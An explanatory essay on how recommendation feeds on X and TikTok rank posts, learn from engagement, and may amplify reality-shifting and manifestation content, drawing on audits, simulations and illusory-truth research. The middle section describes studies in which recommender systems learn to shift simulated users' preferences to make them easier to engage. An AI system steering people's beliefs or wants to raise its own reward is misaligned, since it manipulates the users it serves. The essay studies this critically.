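If a feed sorted posts purely by score, one creator's eight posts from this morning might all appear at the top. X therefore lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. A further step picks high-scoring posts that aren't too alike and sorts them by score.

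X can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, if fewer than about 1,000 people have seen it. Without this boost, a model that relies on past behaviour would rarely show anything from unknown authors. Finally, X selects 50 posts and runs its visibility checks on them, which leaves about 35 for the user. The Chinese platform sends 10 to 20 videos at a time.

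This varies the authors and material in a feed, but not necessarily the opinions. Ten shifting tutorials by ten different creators avoid the penalty for repeat authors. The later step thins them out only if their embeddings are close together, and it could equally remove a sceptical video for resembling the tutorials it criticises. X's model also scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so a good rebuttal in the same batch doesn't lower a tutorial's score.

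### Logging and retraining

The Chinese platform shows one video at a time, as TikTok does. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Luo and colleagues point out that a shopper on Amazon can ignore a suggestion without considering it, but a user here has to respond to every video, if only by swiping it away.

Suppose the girl finishes the shifting tutorial without tapping like, commenting or sharing. The log now includes one finished tutorial, and her history is an input the next time the app requests videos. Suppose her predicted chance of finishing another tutorial rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and nothing else changes. The second tutorial's score then rises from 1.24 to 1.32. A football video with a score of 1.28 would have ranked above that tutorial before, but now ranks below it. The sceptical video's score may also rise a little, since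 it is about the same subject, but it started at 0.73.

The log doesn't record why she finished. She may even have fallen asleep, because a video on this platform replays until somebody swipes.

The effect isn't always immediate. JOPR found that X can reuse a list of already scored posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes quickly may get much the same feed as before. More slowly, the girl's behaviour also slightly changes the predictions for other people with histories like hers, because the company periodically updates the model using everyone's logs. This creates a feedback loop in which the posts people see affect what they do, and their behaviour affects what the system shows next.

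The logs contain reactions only to videos that the system showed. If the system wrongly predicts that the girl would dislike sceptical videos, it seldom shows her one, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. Luo and colleagues call this an "inaction zone", in which a user's ordinary behaviour never gives the system enough reason to update. They argue that escaping it takes an outside push, and they tested this in 2022 by having the platform temporarily boost one kind of video. The same problem could keep tutorials on shifting from reaching people who would have loved them, so it doesn't favour self-deceptive content in particular.

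### Why engagement is a poor measure of what people want

Platforms infer what people want from what they do, which is reasonable up to a point. Someone who finishes every football video and skips every cooking video probably prefers football. But people often do things they would rather not do, like finishing a bowl of crisps after they have stopped enjoying them.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has two systems for making choices. System 1 is impulsive and responds to the appeal of the next item, while System 2 considers whether the item is worth the time. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but once the user is scrolling, an item that appeals strongly enough to System 1 keeps her there regardless of what System 2 would prefer, and the platform can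 observe only that she stayed.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that, on reflection, the girl would say each of the first five videos in a session is worth 2 points to her and each later one is worth −1, because she should be asleep. After the fifth, she leaves as soon as a video fails to trigger the impulse to keep watching. If each video triggers it with probability p, she watches an average of p/(1 − p) more videos.

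| Chance that a video triggers the impulse | Average videos watched | Value to her on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

As the videos get harder to resist, she watches more and benefits less. In the last row she would be better off never opening the app, and if she realises this she will delete it. The platform's engagement figures would climb steadily until she suddenly left. In their fuller model, Kleinberg and his co-authors derive both long sessions that are worth little to the user and rising engagement that ends with people quitting "cold turkey".

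More engagement can also be good for the user in their model. If the platform found better videos, so that the first eight were worth watching instead of the first five, she would stay longer and benefit more. But a longer session looks similar in the logs whether or not the extra time benefited her. Kleinberg and his co-authors make this point about a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even if a charity ran TikTok and ranked videos by engagement.

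These mathematical results describe an imagined user and don't establish how many real sessions resemble the last row. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) provides some related evidence that people engage with things that annoy them. It reports on a study of 715 X users, which found that they were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

A feed could ask people what they want to see when they stop to consider it, which researchers call their reflective preference. In many cases this is better evidence of what people want than clicks are, but it can inherit whatever self-deception is already there. Asking would help the girl who is up too late. It would do less for a committed shifter, who may say on careful reflection that she wants more tutorials because she thinks they will get her to Hogwarts. Her impulses and her considered judgement agree.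 If the belief is false, she may come to regret the time she spent on it, but only after she stops believing. People's stated wishes can also be too high-minded, as when many of us claim to want more documentaries.

### Can a feed change what people want?

The recommender system tries to predict the girl's tastes, which we have treated as fixed so far, but the videos it shows her may also change them. She might be indifferent to shifting in March and writing a script in April, partly because of what her feed showed her. A preference shift is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants or believes.

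Researchers often ask whether a recommender system has an "incentive" to cause such shifts, meaning whether causing them would raise the number that the system is trained to maximise. The answer depends on what that number is.

In another invented case, a cooking video would score 0.9 and leave the girl's interests unchanged, so the next cooking video would also score 0.9. A shifting tutorial would score only 0.8 today but would make her keener on shifting, so later tutorials would score 1.2. A system that maximises only the next score picks the cooking video. Its calculation leaves out the later 1.2, and in this sense it has no incentive to change her. But if the tutorial scored 0.95 today, the same system would pick it, and she would become keener on shifting even though that effect played no part in the choice.

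Now suppose that the system maximises the total over the next ten videos. Ten cooking videos bring in 9 points, while a tutorial followed by nine more tutorials brings in 0.8 + 9 × 1.2, or 11.6. The system now does better by accepting a slightly worse result on the first video, because the user is easier to engage afterwards. It can find this strategy without any theory of persuasion, using only data in which people who watched such tutorials engaged more afterwards.

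Rewarding a system for keeping users over years could also protect people. Most of the shifters who answered the Reddit questionnaires had never managed to shift. If disappointed shifters tend to give up on the app, such a system would do better to show fewer tutorials. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether disappointed shifters leave.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a company could create the long-run incentive by accident. They built a simple test in which a program can accept a smaller reward now to put itself in a better position on the next turn. A program that learns only from immediate rewards should never do this. But some programs learned to do it when the researchers added an outer layer of training, which ran several programs at once and periodically replaced the worst performers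 with copies of the best. Programs that happened to improve their own future circumstances had collected more reward by the time the outer layer compared them, so it kept them. In a toy model of a news site, training with the same sort of outer layer got better results by changing the simulated readers.

Platforms may do something similar by hand. A company could train its model to predict only the next like or share, test two sets of weights for a month, and keep whichever set brought more people back. Its engineers could truthfully say that the model predicts only reactions to the next video, even though they had chosen the weights for their long-run effects on users. The Chinese platform's revenue from adverts, virtual gifts and shopping depends on usage, so it has good commercial reasons to care whether users are still coming back next month.

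Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues studied the deliberate case in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period with simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. These recommenders tended to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers also propose using past logs to estimate how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before a company releases it. Using such an estimate requires deciding which shifts are acceptable, because people's interests also change without a feed, and a feed can change them in harmless ways, as when a girl discovers astronomy through TikTok.

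Both papers' experiments use simulated users, who changed because the researchers programmed them to be changeable. The experiments are good evidence that an optimiser will exploit such users when it can, but almost no evidence of how changeable a real fifteen-year-old is.

### Simulating the whole loop

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) built a model of both the feed's choices and the users' opinions, inspired by TikTok's For You feed. Each user has an opinion about some statement, from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete support). Their example is vaccine safety, but the statement could be "people can shift realities". Each video has a fixed stance on the same scale, and the stances are evenly spaced between −1 and 1.

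In each round, every user gets one video and watches a fraction of it:

fraction watched = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × opinion × stance))

Users therefore watch more than half of a video on their own side, less than half of one on the other side, and exactly half of a neutral one. They may also press like or dislike. They usually like videos close to their own opinion, ignore those some way off and dislike those very far away. Then their opinion moves:

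new opinion = 0.9 × [fraction watched × stance + (1 − fraction watched) × current opinion] + 0.1 × original opinion

The 0.9 represents how easily the user is influenced, and the last term keeps a little of the opinion she started with. The feed next gives each stance a score for each user:

score = (1 − ω) × (A + B)/2 + ω × C

A is how often the user has liked this stance when the feed showed it to her. B increases with how much of it she has watched. C is the stance's share of everybody's recent likes, and the parameter ω sets how much this popularity counts relative to personal taste. The feed then picks a stance at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(α × score). A higher α makes the feed favor high-scoring stances more strongly. For example, if one stance scores 0.5 higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to appear when α is 2, and about 33 times as likely when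 α is 7.

This feed only responds to past engagement and doesn't plan ahead, so any shift in users' opinions is a side effect, like the one in the cooking example.

Davidson and Ye ran the model with 500 users for 1,000 rounds and repeated each setting 50 times. Some populations started mostly neutral and others started divided. With 21 stances, raising α made the neutral populations more extreme. At high values of α, their average squared opinion, which Davidson and Ye use to measure radicalisation, rose by about 69%. But the divided populations became slightly less extreme.

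The number of available stances mattered even more. When there were only two, −1 and 1, engagement was very high and almost everyone ended up near one extreme or the other. With three to nine, a single stance tended to go viral and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more, most users could find videos close to what they already thought, and opinions barely moved. This helps explain why earlier models produced different results. Rossi and colleagues (2021) offered one simulated user two extreme articles and found that the feed radicalised him, while Lanzetti and colleagues (2023) allowed articles of every stance and found that the overall spread of opinion stayed the same.

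Popularity usually made opinions less extreme. When ω was above one half, one stance generally took over, usually a mild one, and opinions moved towards it. Davidson and Ye compare this to real viral content, much of which is harmless jokes. But the moderating effect depends on which stance takes over. When the model included no neutral stance, a non-neutral one could go viral, and opinions gathered around it instead. If a video claiming that the universe will provide rent money went viral, the same mechanism would presumably pull people towards believing it.

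There are good reasons not to take the numbers literally. Suppose the girl starts at 0.2, slightly open to the idea of shifting, and the feed shows her a tutorial with a stance of 1. Under the equations, she watches 73% of it and her opinion jumps to 0.73, so one video turns mild curiosity into firm belief. A mild sceptic at −0.2 watches 27% and ends up at 0.09, just on the believers' side. When Davidson and Ye reduced the 0.9 to 0.2, they found the same general patterns with smaller effects, but a single video still takes the girl from 0.2 to 0.32. The equations also imply that a user who exactly agrees with a video likes it more than 99.9% of the time, whereas most people scroll past many videos they agree with.

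The model also rests on the assumptions that people watch what they agree with and that watching always moves their beliefs towards the video's position. Neither assumption fits a viewer who watches shifting tutorials to make fun of them. The finding that X users engage more with posts they disagree with is also evidence against the first assumption, at least on X.

Finally, the model measures how far opinions are from the middle, which is not always the best place for them to be. On many political questions, a population that drifts towards 0 may well get along better. But on whether a teenager can move her consciousness to Hogwarts, 0 means being undecided. A feed that moved a convinced sceptic to 0 would make her beliefs less accurate, yet it would count as a success on both of the model's measures of opinion.

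## Do feeds amplify this content?

Researchers use simulations to explore what a feed might do to hypothetical users, and audits to find out what real feeds recommend. In an audit, they usually open test accounts, control how those accounts behave and record the videos that appear. Nobody appears to have published an audit of reality-shifting or manifestation videos. The closest audits cover mental health videos, which include a lot of self-diagnosis, and videos about conspiracy theories such as the flat earth.

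### Amplified compared with what?

A feed amplifies content when it shows it to more people, or more often, than some comparison feed would. People often leave out the comparison, and the answer can depend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shifting tutorials make up 20% of a girl's TikTok feed. Compared with a random selection of videos, which might be 0.1% tutorials, the feed increases their share 200-fold. Compared with the latest posts from accounts she follows, which might be 60% tutorials if she follows a lot of shifters, it reduces their share. Compared with what she would choose freely from every video on the app, which might also be 20% tutorials, it does neither.

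Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, list five ways to audit an algorithm, including reading its code and getting help from real users. They chose the method most TikTok audits use, in which programs pose as users. This method suits experiments because two accounts can behave identically except in one respect, such as whether they finish videos about depression. If their feeds differ by more than chance, that behaviour caused the difference.

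The method also works without the platform's help, as Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems*. But most platforms forbid the accounts it uses, and some may be able to detect them and treat them differently.

### Accounts that watch mental health videos

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts in the United States from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, with phrases such as "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each, then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the For You feed without searching again.

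An AI model took about seven seconds to judge whether each video was about mental health. A third of the accounts then watched the mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else. Another third did the reverse. The rest watched every video for six to eight seconds. The experiment had six conditions, with five accounts in each. The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, so watch time was the only signal they sent after the searches.

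The audit recorded 8,727 videos, and these are the shares that the AI model labelled as related to mental health:

| What the account did with mental health videos | After distress searches | After help searches |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them for longer | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Watched everything briefly | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Skipped them and watched the rest | 12.6% | 10.9% |

What the accounts watched affected their feeds far more than what they had searched for. All six groups got similar amounts of mental health content on the first day. The amount then rose for several days before levelling off for accounts that watched it, while for the others it fell sharply on the second day and changed little afterwards.

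The searches did affect what kind of mental health videos appeared. Among the accounts that kept watching, those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, though they still got both. Those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. The most common potentially harmful types were self-diagnosis, such as misleading symptom checklists, and "toxic positivity", a "good vibes only" attitude that belittles clinical distress or discourages people from getting professional help. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common.

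The audit's category closest to manifestation is toxic positivity. A video telling a depressed viewer to assume she is already happy and to ignore anyone who suggests seeing a doctor would fit both. But the audit did not count manifestation videos separately, and many of them have nothing to do with illness.

The labels are also rather unreliable. Jamie and colleagues checked the AI model against one person's judgement of 100 videos. The model flagged every video the person considered relevant, but the person considered 37% of the flagged videos irrelevant. The model flagged about a quarter of all the videos in the audit, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the unrelated ones. An account that received no mental health videos would therefore appear to get about 11%, which is close to what the avoiding accounts got. The avoiding accounts' averages also include the videos they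 found by searching on the first day.

This weakens the paper's conclusion that avoidance reduces mental health content without eliminating it. The difference between watching and avoiding is much more reliable, because the same errors affect both groups. Roughly correcting for the errors lowers the 45% only to about 38%.

The amount of harmful content is less certain. The model was worse at recognising harmful videos than mental health videos in general. In the appendix, potentially harmful videos also make up 22.5% of everything the watching accounts saw, but 42.4% of what the feed recommended to them. Nearly everything they saw came from the feed, so these figures can't both be right.

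### How quickly does a feed narrow?

An earlier audit also ran each account for about a week, but its accounts watched far more videos and gave TikTok much stronger signals of interest. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used programs to simulate users interested in gaming, food or both. The programs liked each matching video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. They left other videos after 5 to 10% of their length. Most accounts watched about 3,000 videos in the summer of 2024.

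On average, TikTok began recommending noticeably more gaming videos after about 66 videos, and more food videos after about 140. The researchers estimate that 200 videos take around an hour and a half to watch, so the gaming accounts' feeds changed within about half an hour. Over the whole run, gaming videos made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, which were the most concentrated, and food videos made up 52% of the food accounts' feeds.

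Baumann and colleagues wanted to compare these feeds with those of accounts that had no particular interests, but TikTok detected and removed those accounts. Instead, they compared the feeds with each account's own feed before the change, and with how often gaming videos reached the food accounts and food videos reached the gaming accounts. Matching videos were far more common than in either comparison. This is good evidence that the feed responds to interests, but it doesn't show whether TikTok gives gaming more or less exposure than a neutral system would.

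As the feeds filled with matching videos, the videos tended to have fewer likes. The accounts were shown popular videos at first, and later ones that fewer people had seen. They also saw fewer new hashtags, partly because gaming videos share many of the same ones.

Few people like every video on a subject and follow every creator, so real feeds probably narrow more slowly. The researchers chose gaming and food because both are plentiful, whereas a new user might scroll for days before seeing a shifting tutorial and having a chance to respond to it.

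### Does the same thing happen with false beliefs?

The audit closest to this topic is Pecher, Tuna and colleagues' *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), which used 68 accounts in the United States. The researchers assigned each account a topic (the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and gave most accounts a side. For example, some were assigned videos claiming that the earth is flat, and others videos debunking the idea. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its assignment.

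Most of the accounts also responded to cooking videos in exactly the same way. This gave the researchers a comparison, because a system that ranked videos only by such responses would be unlikely to favour one subject over the other.

One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on their other subject. Cooking videos soon dominated their feeds, and almost none on the other subject appeared. Three days later, the researchers had these accounts watch another 25 videos on the other subject, with little effect.

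Another 32 accounts, eight for each subject, began with no cooking content and then used the For You feed for up to about an hour a day for 15 days. The US politics accounts got 5,117 political videos in total, or more than 40 per account per day. The flat-earth accounts got 735 videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six. Flat-earth videos became more common at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days.

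Showing interest in a strange belief doesn't necessarily fill a person's feed with it. TikTok may have been holding back subjects associated with misinformation, or there may simply be more good videos about cooking. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains everything, because the leading hashtags on vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses but the feed treated them very differently.

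Reality shifting is hard to place among these subjects. Like the flat earth, it is a fringe belief that most people would reject. But TikTok had over 40 million posts about it in 2024, so a shortage of videos would not limit its spread, and a tutorial on visiting Hogwarts does not look dangerous the way a false claim about vaccines does. If TikTok treats shifting as harmless entertainment, videos about it might spread more like cooking videos.

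The flat-earth accounts that favoured debunking videos got an average of about eight flat-earth videos of any kind in 15 days. Those that favoured videos supporting the theory got far more, and even got more debunking videos than the first group. The same might be true of shifting. If so, sceptical explanations would mostly reach people who were already watching tutorials, and would still be a small part of what those people saw.

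### How long do these findings last?

Platforms change their systems often, so an audit can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated TikTok audits from a few years before (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but the team found that watch time now mattered most. They also found that measuring personalisation differently could produce completely different findings.

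They also requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found that the system may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. The follow button on TikTok's website did not seem to work even for ordinary users. Baumann and colleagues also ran their accounts through a web browser, as did Pecher and colleagues, so watching videos may have had more effect on the recommendations in those audits than liking or following did.

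Searching for harmful content without watching it seems to have little effect on the feed. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had automated accounts in France, Italy and Sweden scroll through their feeds, search for harmful subjects and then scroll again. An AI model classified between 35% and 56% of the search results as harmful, usually well above the share in the feed just before. Afterwards the feed went back to normal. The accounts scrolled on after a second or less, so TikTok had almost no watch time to learn from.

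The model's labels in this audit agreed only moderately with human judges' labels, and much of the content it labeled harmful was sexually suggestive. But the result fits the mental health audit, where the effect of a day of searching faded quickly unless the account kept watching.

### Evidence from people's own feeds

Programs can behave more consistently than people, but they don't get bored, curious or upset. In December 2025, The Washington Post published an analysis of viewing histories it had collected from nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint, *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, it took an average of 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one full video about mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics.

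The Post sorted the videos by keywords in their speech and on-screen text. For each video a user saw, it compared the number of videos on the same subject among the previous 50 and the next 50. It averaged the change separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and videos they skipped.

Suppose that finishing a cat video is followed by 0.13 more cat videos, on average, and skipping one is followed by 0.10 fewer. Offsetting one full view would then take 1.3 skips. A figure of 2.2 could mean that watching has a larger effect, that skipping has a smaller one, or both.

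TikTok's spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The article quotes no company figures to counter the Post's, but the Post's figures still call for caution because someone who finishes a video about ADHD may be getting more interested in the subject that week, and may also be searching for it, reading comments and following people. The extra videos that follow would then result partly from those other actions. The main advantage of an audit account is that it has no such interests outside the experiment.

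People may also skip mental health videos less decisively. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that these videos may be hard to get rid of because users want to engage with them only some of the time. If users hesitate for a few seconds before swiping, TikTok gets a mixed signal. One user in the analysis, Amy Russell, was glad to learn about ADHD from TikTok and later got a diagnosis from a doctor. After that, she couldn't get the videos off her feed, where roughly one video in eleven was about mental health.

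Manifestation content might hold people's attention for the same reason. A person who is embarrassed by tarot readings may still pause on one that claims to tell her whether her ex will text.

The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made mental health videos more likely to appear, so people can come across the subject without looking for it. *How "Dr. TikTok" Suggests a Diagnosis* (Aiken, 2026) describes a smaller study in which a researcher named Petronis used a new account for two months without searching for ADHD or autism. The feed recommended 467 videos about ADHD, autism and "neurodivergence". Petronis analysed the 100 with the most engagement. Many addressed the viewer as "you", treated everyday habits such as preferring small spoons as signs of a condition, and dismissed experts.

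This example shows well how a feed can suggest a diagnosis to someone who never asked about one. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because it involves one account and the summary gives no total for the other videos the account received. If the account saw 40 videos a day, the 467 videos would be about a fifth of its feed. At 400 a day, which is typical on the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied, they would be about 2%. The account could also have signaled an interest in ADHD without searching, because a researcher waiting for ADHD videos will probably look at them for longer than at videos about football.

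### Does accuracy affect engagement?

TikTok ranks videos by predicted engagement, so inaccurate videos would have an advantage if people engaged with them more than with accurate ones. Rainer and Beyens (2026), in *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok*, tested whether people do, using 210 English-language videos found by searching for terms such as "depression symptoms". They scored each video from 0 to 4 for how well it matched the official diagnostic criteria. The average was 1.21, and videos by medical professionals did not score significantly higher than the rest.

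Accuracy did not predict the total number of likes, comments, saves and shares. Videos got more engagement if they included personal experiences, emotional appeals or background music. They got less if the creator talked straight to the camera or relied mainly on text.

On this evidence, an engagement-ranked feed neither favours nor penalises a video for being wrong. The features that did attract engagement are easy to include in a manifestation video. The lucky girl trend had its own song, and shifters tell moving stories about people they have met in other realities. Someone explaining why shifting feels real would probably talk to the camera or use a lot of text.

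Applying the result so directly has some problems. The score measured how completely a video covered the criteria, so a short video about two real symptoms would score badly even if everything in it was accurate. Likes and shares also don't measure watch time, which seems to matter most on TikTok. And all the videos had done well enough to appear in a search, so the sample may have missed inaccurate videos that nobody liked.

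A larger review, *Quality, reliability and misinformation in mental health and neurodivergence content* (Carter, Gracey and colleagues, 2026), is often cited as evidence that TikTok's algorithm spreads misinformation. It combined 27 studies covering 5,057 social media posts. The share of posts containing misinformation ranged from 0% to 56.9% across the studies, and rates were higher on TikTok than on YouTube. In a University of East Anglia press release, Carter said that TikTok's algorithms push engaging content and are "a major driver of misinformation".

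The review did not test that claim, because it measured how accurate posts were but not how often feeds recommended them or how much engagement they got. Even its comparison between platforms is weak. Carter's doctoral thesis, *Scroll, Like, Believe?* (2025), contains an earlier version of the review with details of each study. Only five of the 27 studies covered TikTok. Their average misinformation rate was about 35%, compared with 22% for YouTube. But the TikTok studies mostly looked at autism and ADHD, while the YouTube studies included subjects such as postpartum depression, where misinformation was rare. The highest rate came from YouTube videos about claustrophobia in MRI scanners.

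Only one study compared TikTok and YouTube on the same subject, dissociative identity disorder. It found misinformation in 10.3% of TikTok videos and 6.7% of YouTube videos, a much smaller difference. The widely reported figure of 52% for ADHD videos comes from a single study of 100 TikToks. National Elf Service's *Scrolling for answers*, an independent appraisal, considers the review well conducted but calls its findings on platforms other than YouTube "tentative at best".

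### Do feeds push these videos, or do people seek them out?

A feed can recommend only what people post. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, collected 1.5 million videos shared in the United States over three years. They estimated that up to 1,000 new conspiracy videos appeared each month, and they treat this as a lower bound. They also found that videos became longer after TikTok introduced its Creativity Program, which pays creators, whether or not the videos were about conspiracies.

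The payments therefore seem to have changed what creators made, but not in a way specific to conspiracy theories. Upload counts are also a poor measure of what people see, because a thousand videos could reach almost nobody, or one of them could reach 20 million people.

Audience demand matters too. According to one explanation for fringe content on YouTube, called *supply and demand*, such videos do well because some people want them and the platform makes them easy to provide. There is some evidence of demand for self-diagnosis videos. *A double-edged hashtag* (2025) found that young adults with diagnosed or self-diagnosed ADHD watched ADHD videos more often than other young adults. They may watch because they find the videos relevant, but some may have diagnosed themselves because of what they watched.

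Researchers argued for years about the same question on YouTube. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which accounts without a viewing history followed recommendations, and about 5% of the paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. But when other researchers studied the browsing of 915 real people, fewer than 1% of the recommendations those people followed were to extreme channels. Haroon and colleagues then gave their own audit accounts a viewing history and concluded that YouTube did direct users, especially right-leaning ones, towards increasingly radical content.

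Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West offer a possible solution to this conflict in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023). They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five political subjects, from far left to far right. The extreme videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the others. The recommender system offered each user 20 videos at a time, based on what the ten most similar users had watched.

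In one simulation, users chose from these offers at random, as an audit program might. Wherever they started, they got more and more extreme recommendations. Users who began with one far-right video, for example, saw the far-right share rise from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. In the other, users chose according to their own tastes. Most ignored the extreme videos, and the system learned to offer fewer.

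The paper also defines amplification more carefully than most audits do. It asks how often a user would watch a subject if she chose from the whole catalogue according to her own tastes:

expected share of a subject = total appeal of its videos to her / total appeal of all videos to her

If a subject's expected share of a user's viewing is 25% and it ends up being 50%, the system has amplified that subject. By this standard, the simulated system gave extreme content a smaller share than expected, even though a test using a program that clicked at random would have shown amplification. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say this happened because the far-left and far-right videos were niche, not because of their politics, and that videos about Japanese carpentry might also get a smaller share than expected.

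The TikTok accounts that got 45% mental health videos had no tastes of their own, which seriously limits what we can conclude from the audit. We can't say whether the feed showed more of these videos than a user would have wanted, because a real person in distress might have wanted 60% or 5%. The audit shows that the feed will supply a lot of this content to anyone who keeps watching it, but not how many people keep watching.

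The model is less reassuring about TikTok than about YouTube, though. Users in the model pick one video from a list of 20 and can ignore the rest, much as people do on YouTube's home page. On TikTok, the next video starts by itself, so someone who would never have clicked on "how to shift to Hogwarts" may watch several seconds of it, and those seconds count as engagement. Manifestation videos also have billions of views, which makes them hardly niche, so the model gives little reason to expect the system to learn to hold them back.

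The model's users also have fixed tastes, as its authors acknowledge, so the feed can't create the demand that it then satisfies. Suppose that a girl has never heard of shifting in March, and her feed shows her a few tutorials. By April, she would choose tutorials for a tenth of her viewing, and they make up a tenth of her feed. The feed has amplified shifting a great deal relative to what she wanted in March, but not at all relative to what she wants in April.

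## Why would seeing a claim in a feed make it feel true?

A girl who sees a few shifting tutorials may come to believe them because she finds the arguments convincing or the stories moving. But claims can also gain credibility without any new evidence. On a feed, the same claim may appear repeatedly, look popular, and seem addressed to her personally. The people who teach the method may also give her a reason to ignore its failures.

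### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). They had people rate 60 plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. One statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that when a Malaysian man goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. People became more confident in the statements that appeared in every session, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the other statements didn't change.

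The usual explanation is that people read familiar statements more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, since most people have heard that Paris is the capital of France far more often than any false alternative. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising, though by less with each repetition.

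In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and after correcting for this they estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. That is small by convention, usually a fraction of a point on a six-point scale. For news headlines, which are closer to what people see on a feed, the effect was only 0.17, and the low end of the margin of error was just above zero.

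### Can repetition help an absurd claim?

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, had 409 people rate how interesting some statements were, answer unrelated questions for about two minutes, and then rate the accuracy of those statements and new ones. Repetition made obscure trivia more credible but had no detectable effect on obvious falsehoods such as "The earth is a perfect square". Their later studies used fabricated political headlines, which most people doubt but few find impossible. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate a week later, even to readers whose politics it contradicted.

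In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Fazio, working with Pennycook and Rand, offered a different interpretation. Repetition might add the same amount of plausibility to every claim, but an absurd claim starts so low that the increase hardly ever changes anyone's answer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned this idea into a formula:

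chance of answering "true" = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

Here p is how plausible the claim seems at first, f is the boost from repetition (zero for a new claim), and Φ uses the normal bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If f is 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Claim | p | "True" when new | "True" when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could go either way | 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| Doubtful | 0 | 16% | 21% |
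| Absurd | −1 | 0.13% | 0.26% |

The boost is the same in each row. It leads eight more people in every hundred to believe the first claim, but only about one more in every 800 to believe the absurd one, an increase that an ordinary experiment could easily miss.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a more sensitive test to look for the missing effect of repetition. They showed 232 people absurd claims, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times each. Participants then rated these and some new absurd claims from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The repeated claims averaged −41.2 and the new ones −43.6, so repetition made the claims seem slightly truer, but people still firmly rejected them. Only about half of the participants rated the repeated claims higher, and 28% rated them lower. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest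 that some people are less susceptible than others, although with eight claims of each kind, some participants would rate the repeated ones lower by chance.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure the effect. Aktepe and Heck reanalysed data from two experiments and found that repetition could affect every claim equally on the underlying plausibility scale but unequally in percentages. For a feed, the percentages matter more because they show how many people end up believing a claim.

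Most adults would probably put the claim that someone can visit Hogwarts in the bottom row of the table. A fourteen-year-old who has heard that some physicists take the multiverse seriously might put it in the middle row, where repetition has more effect.

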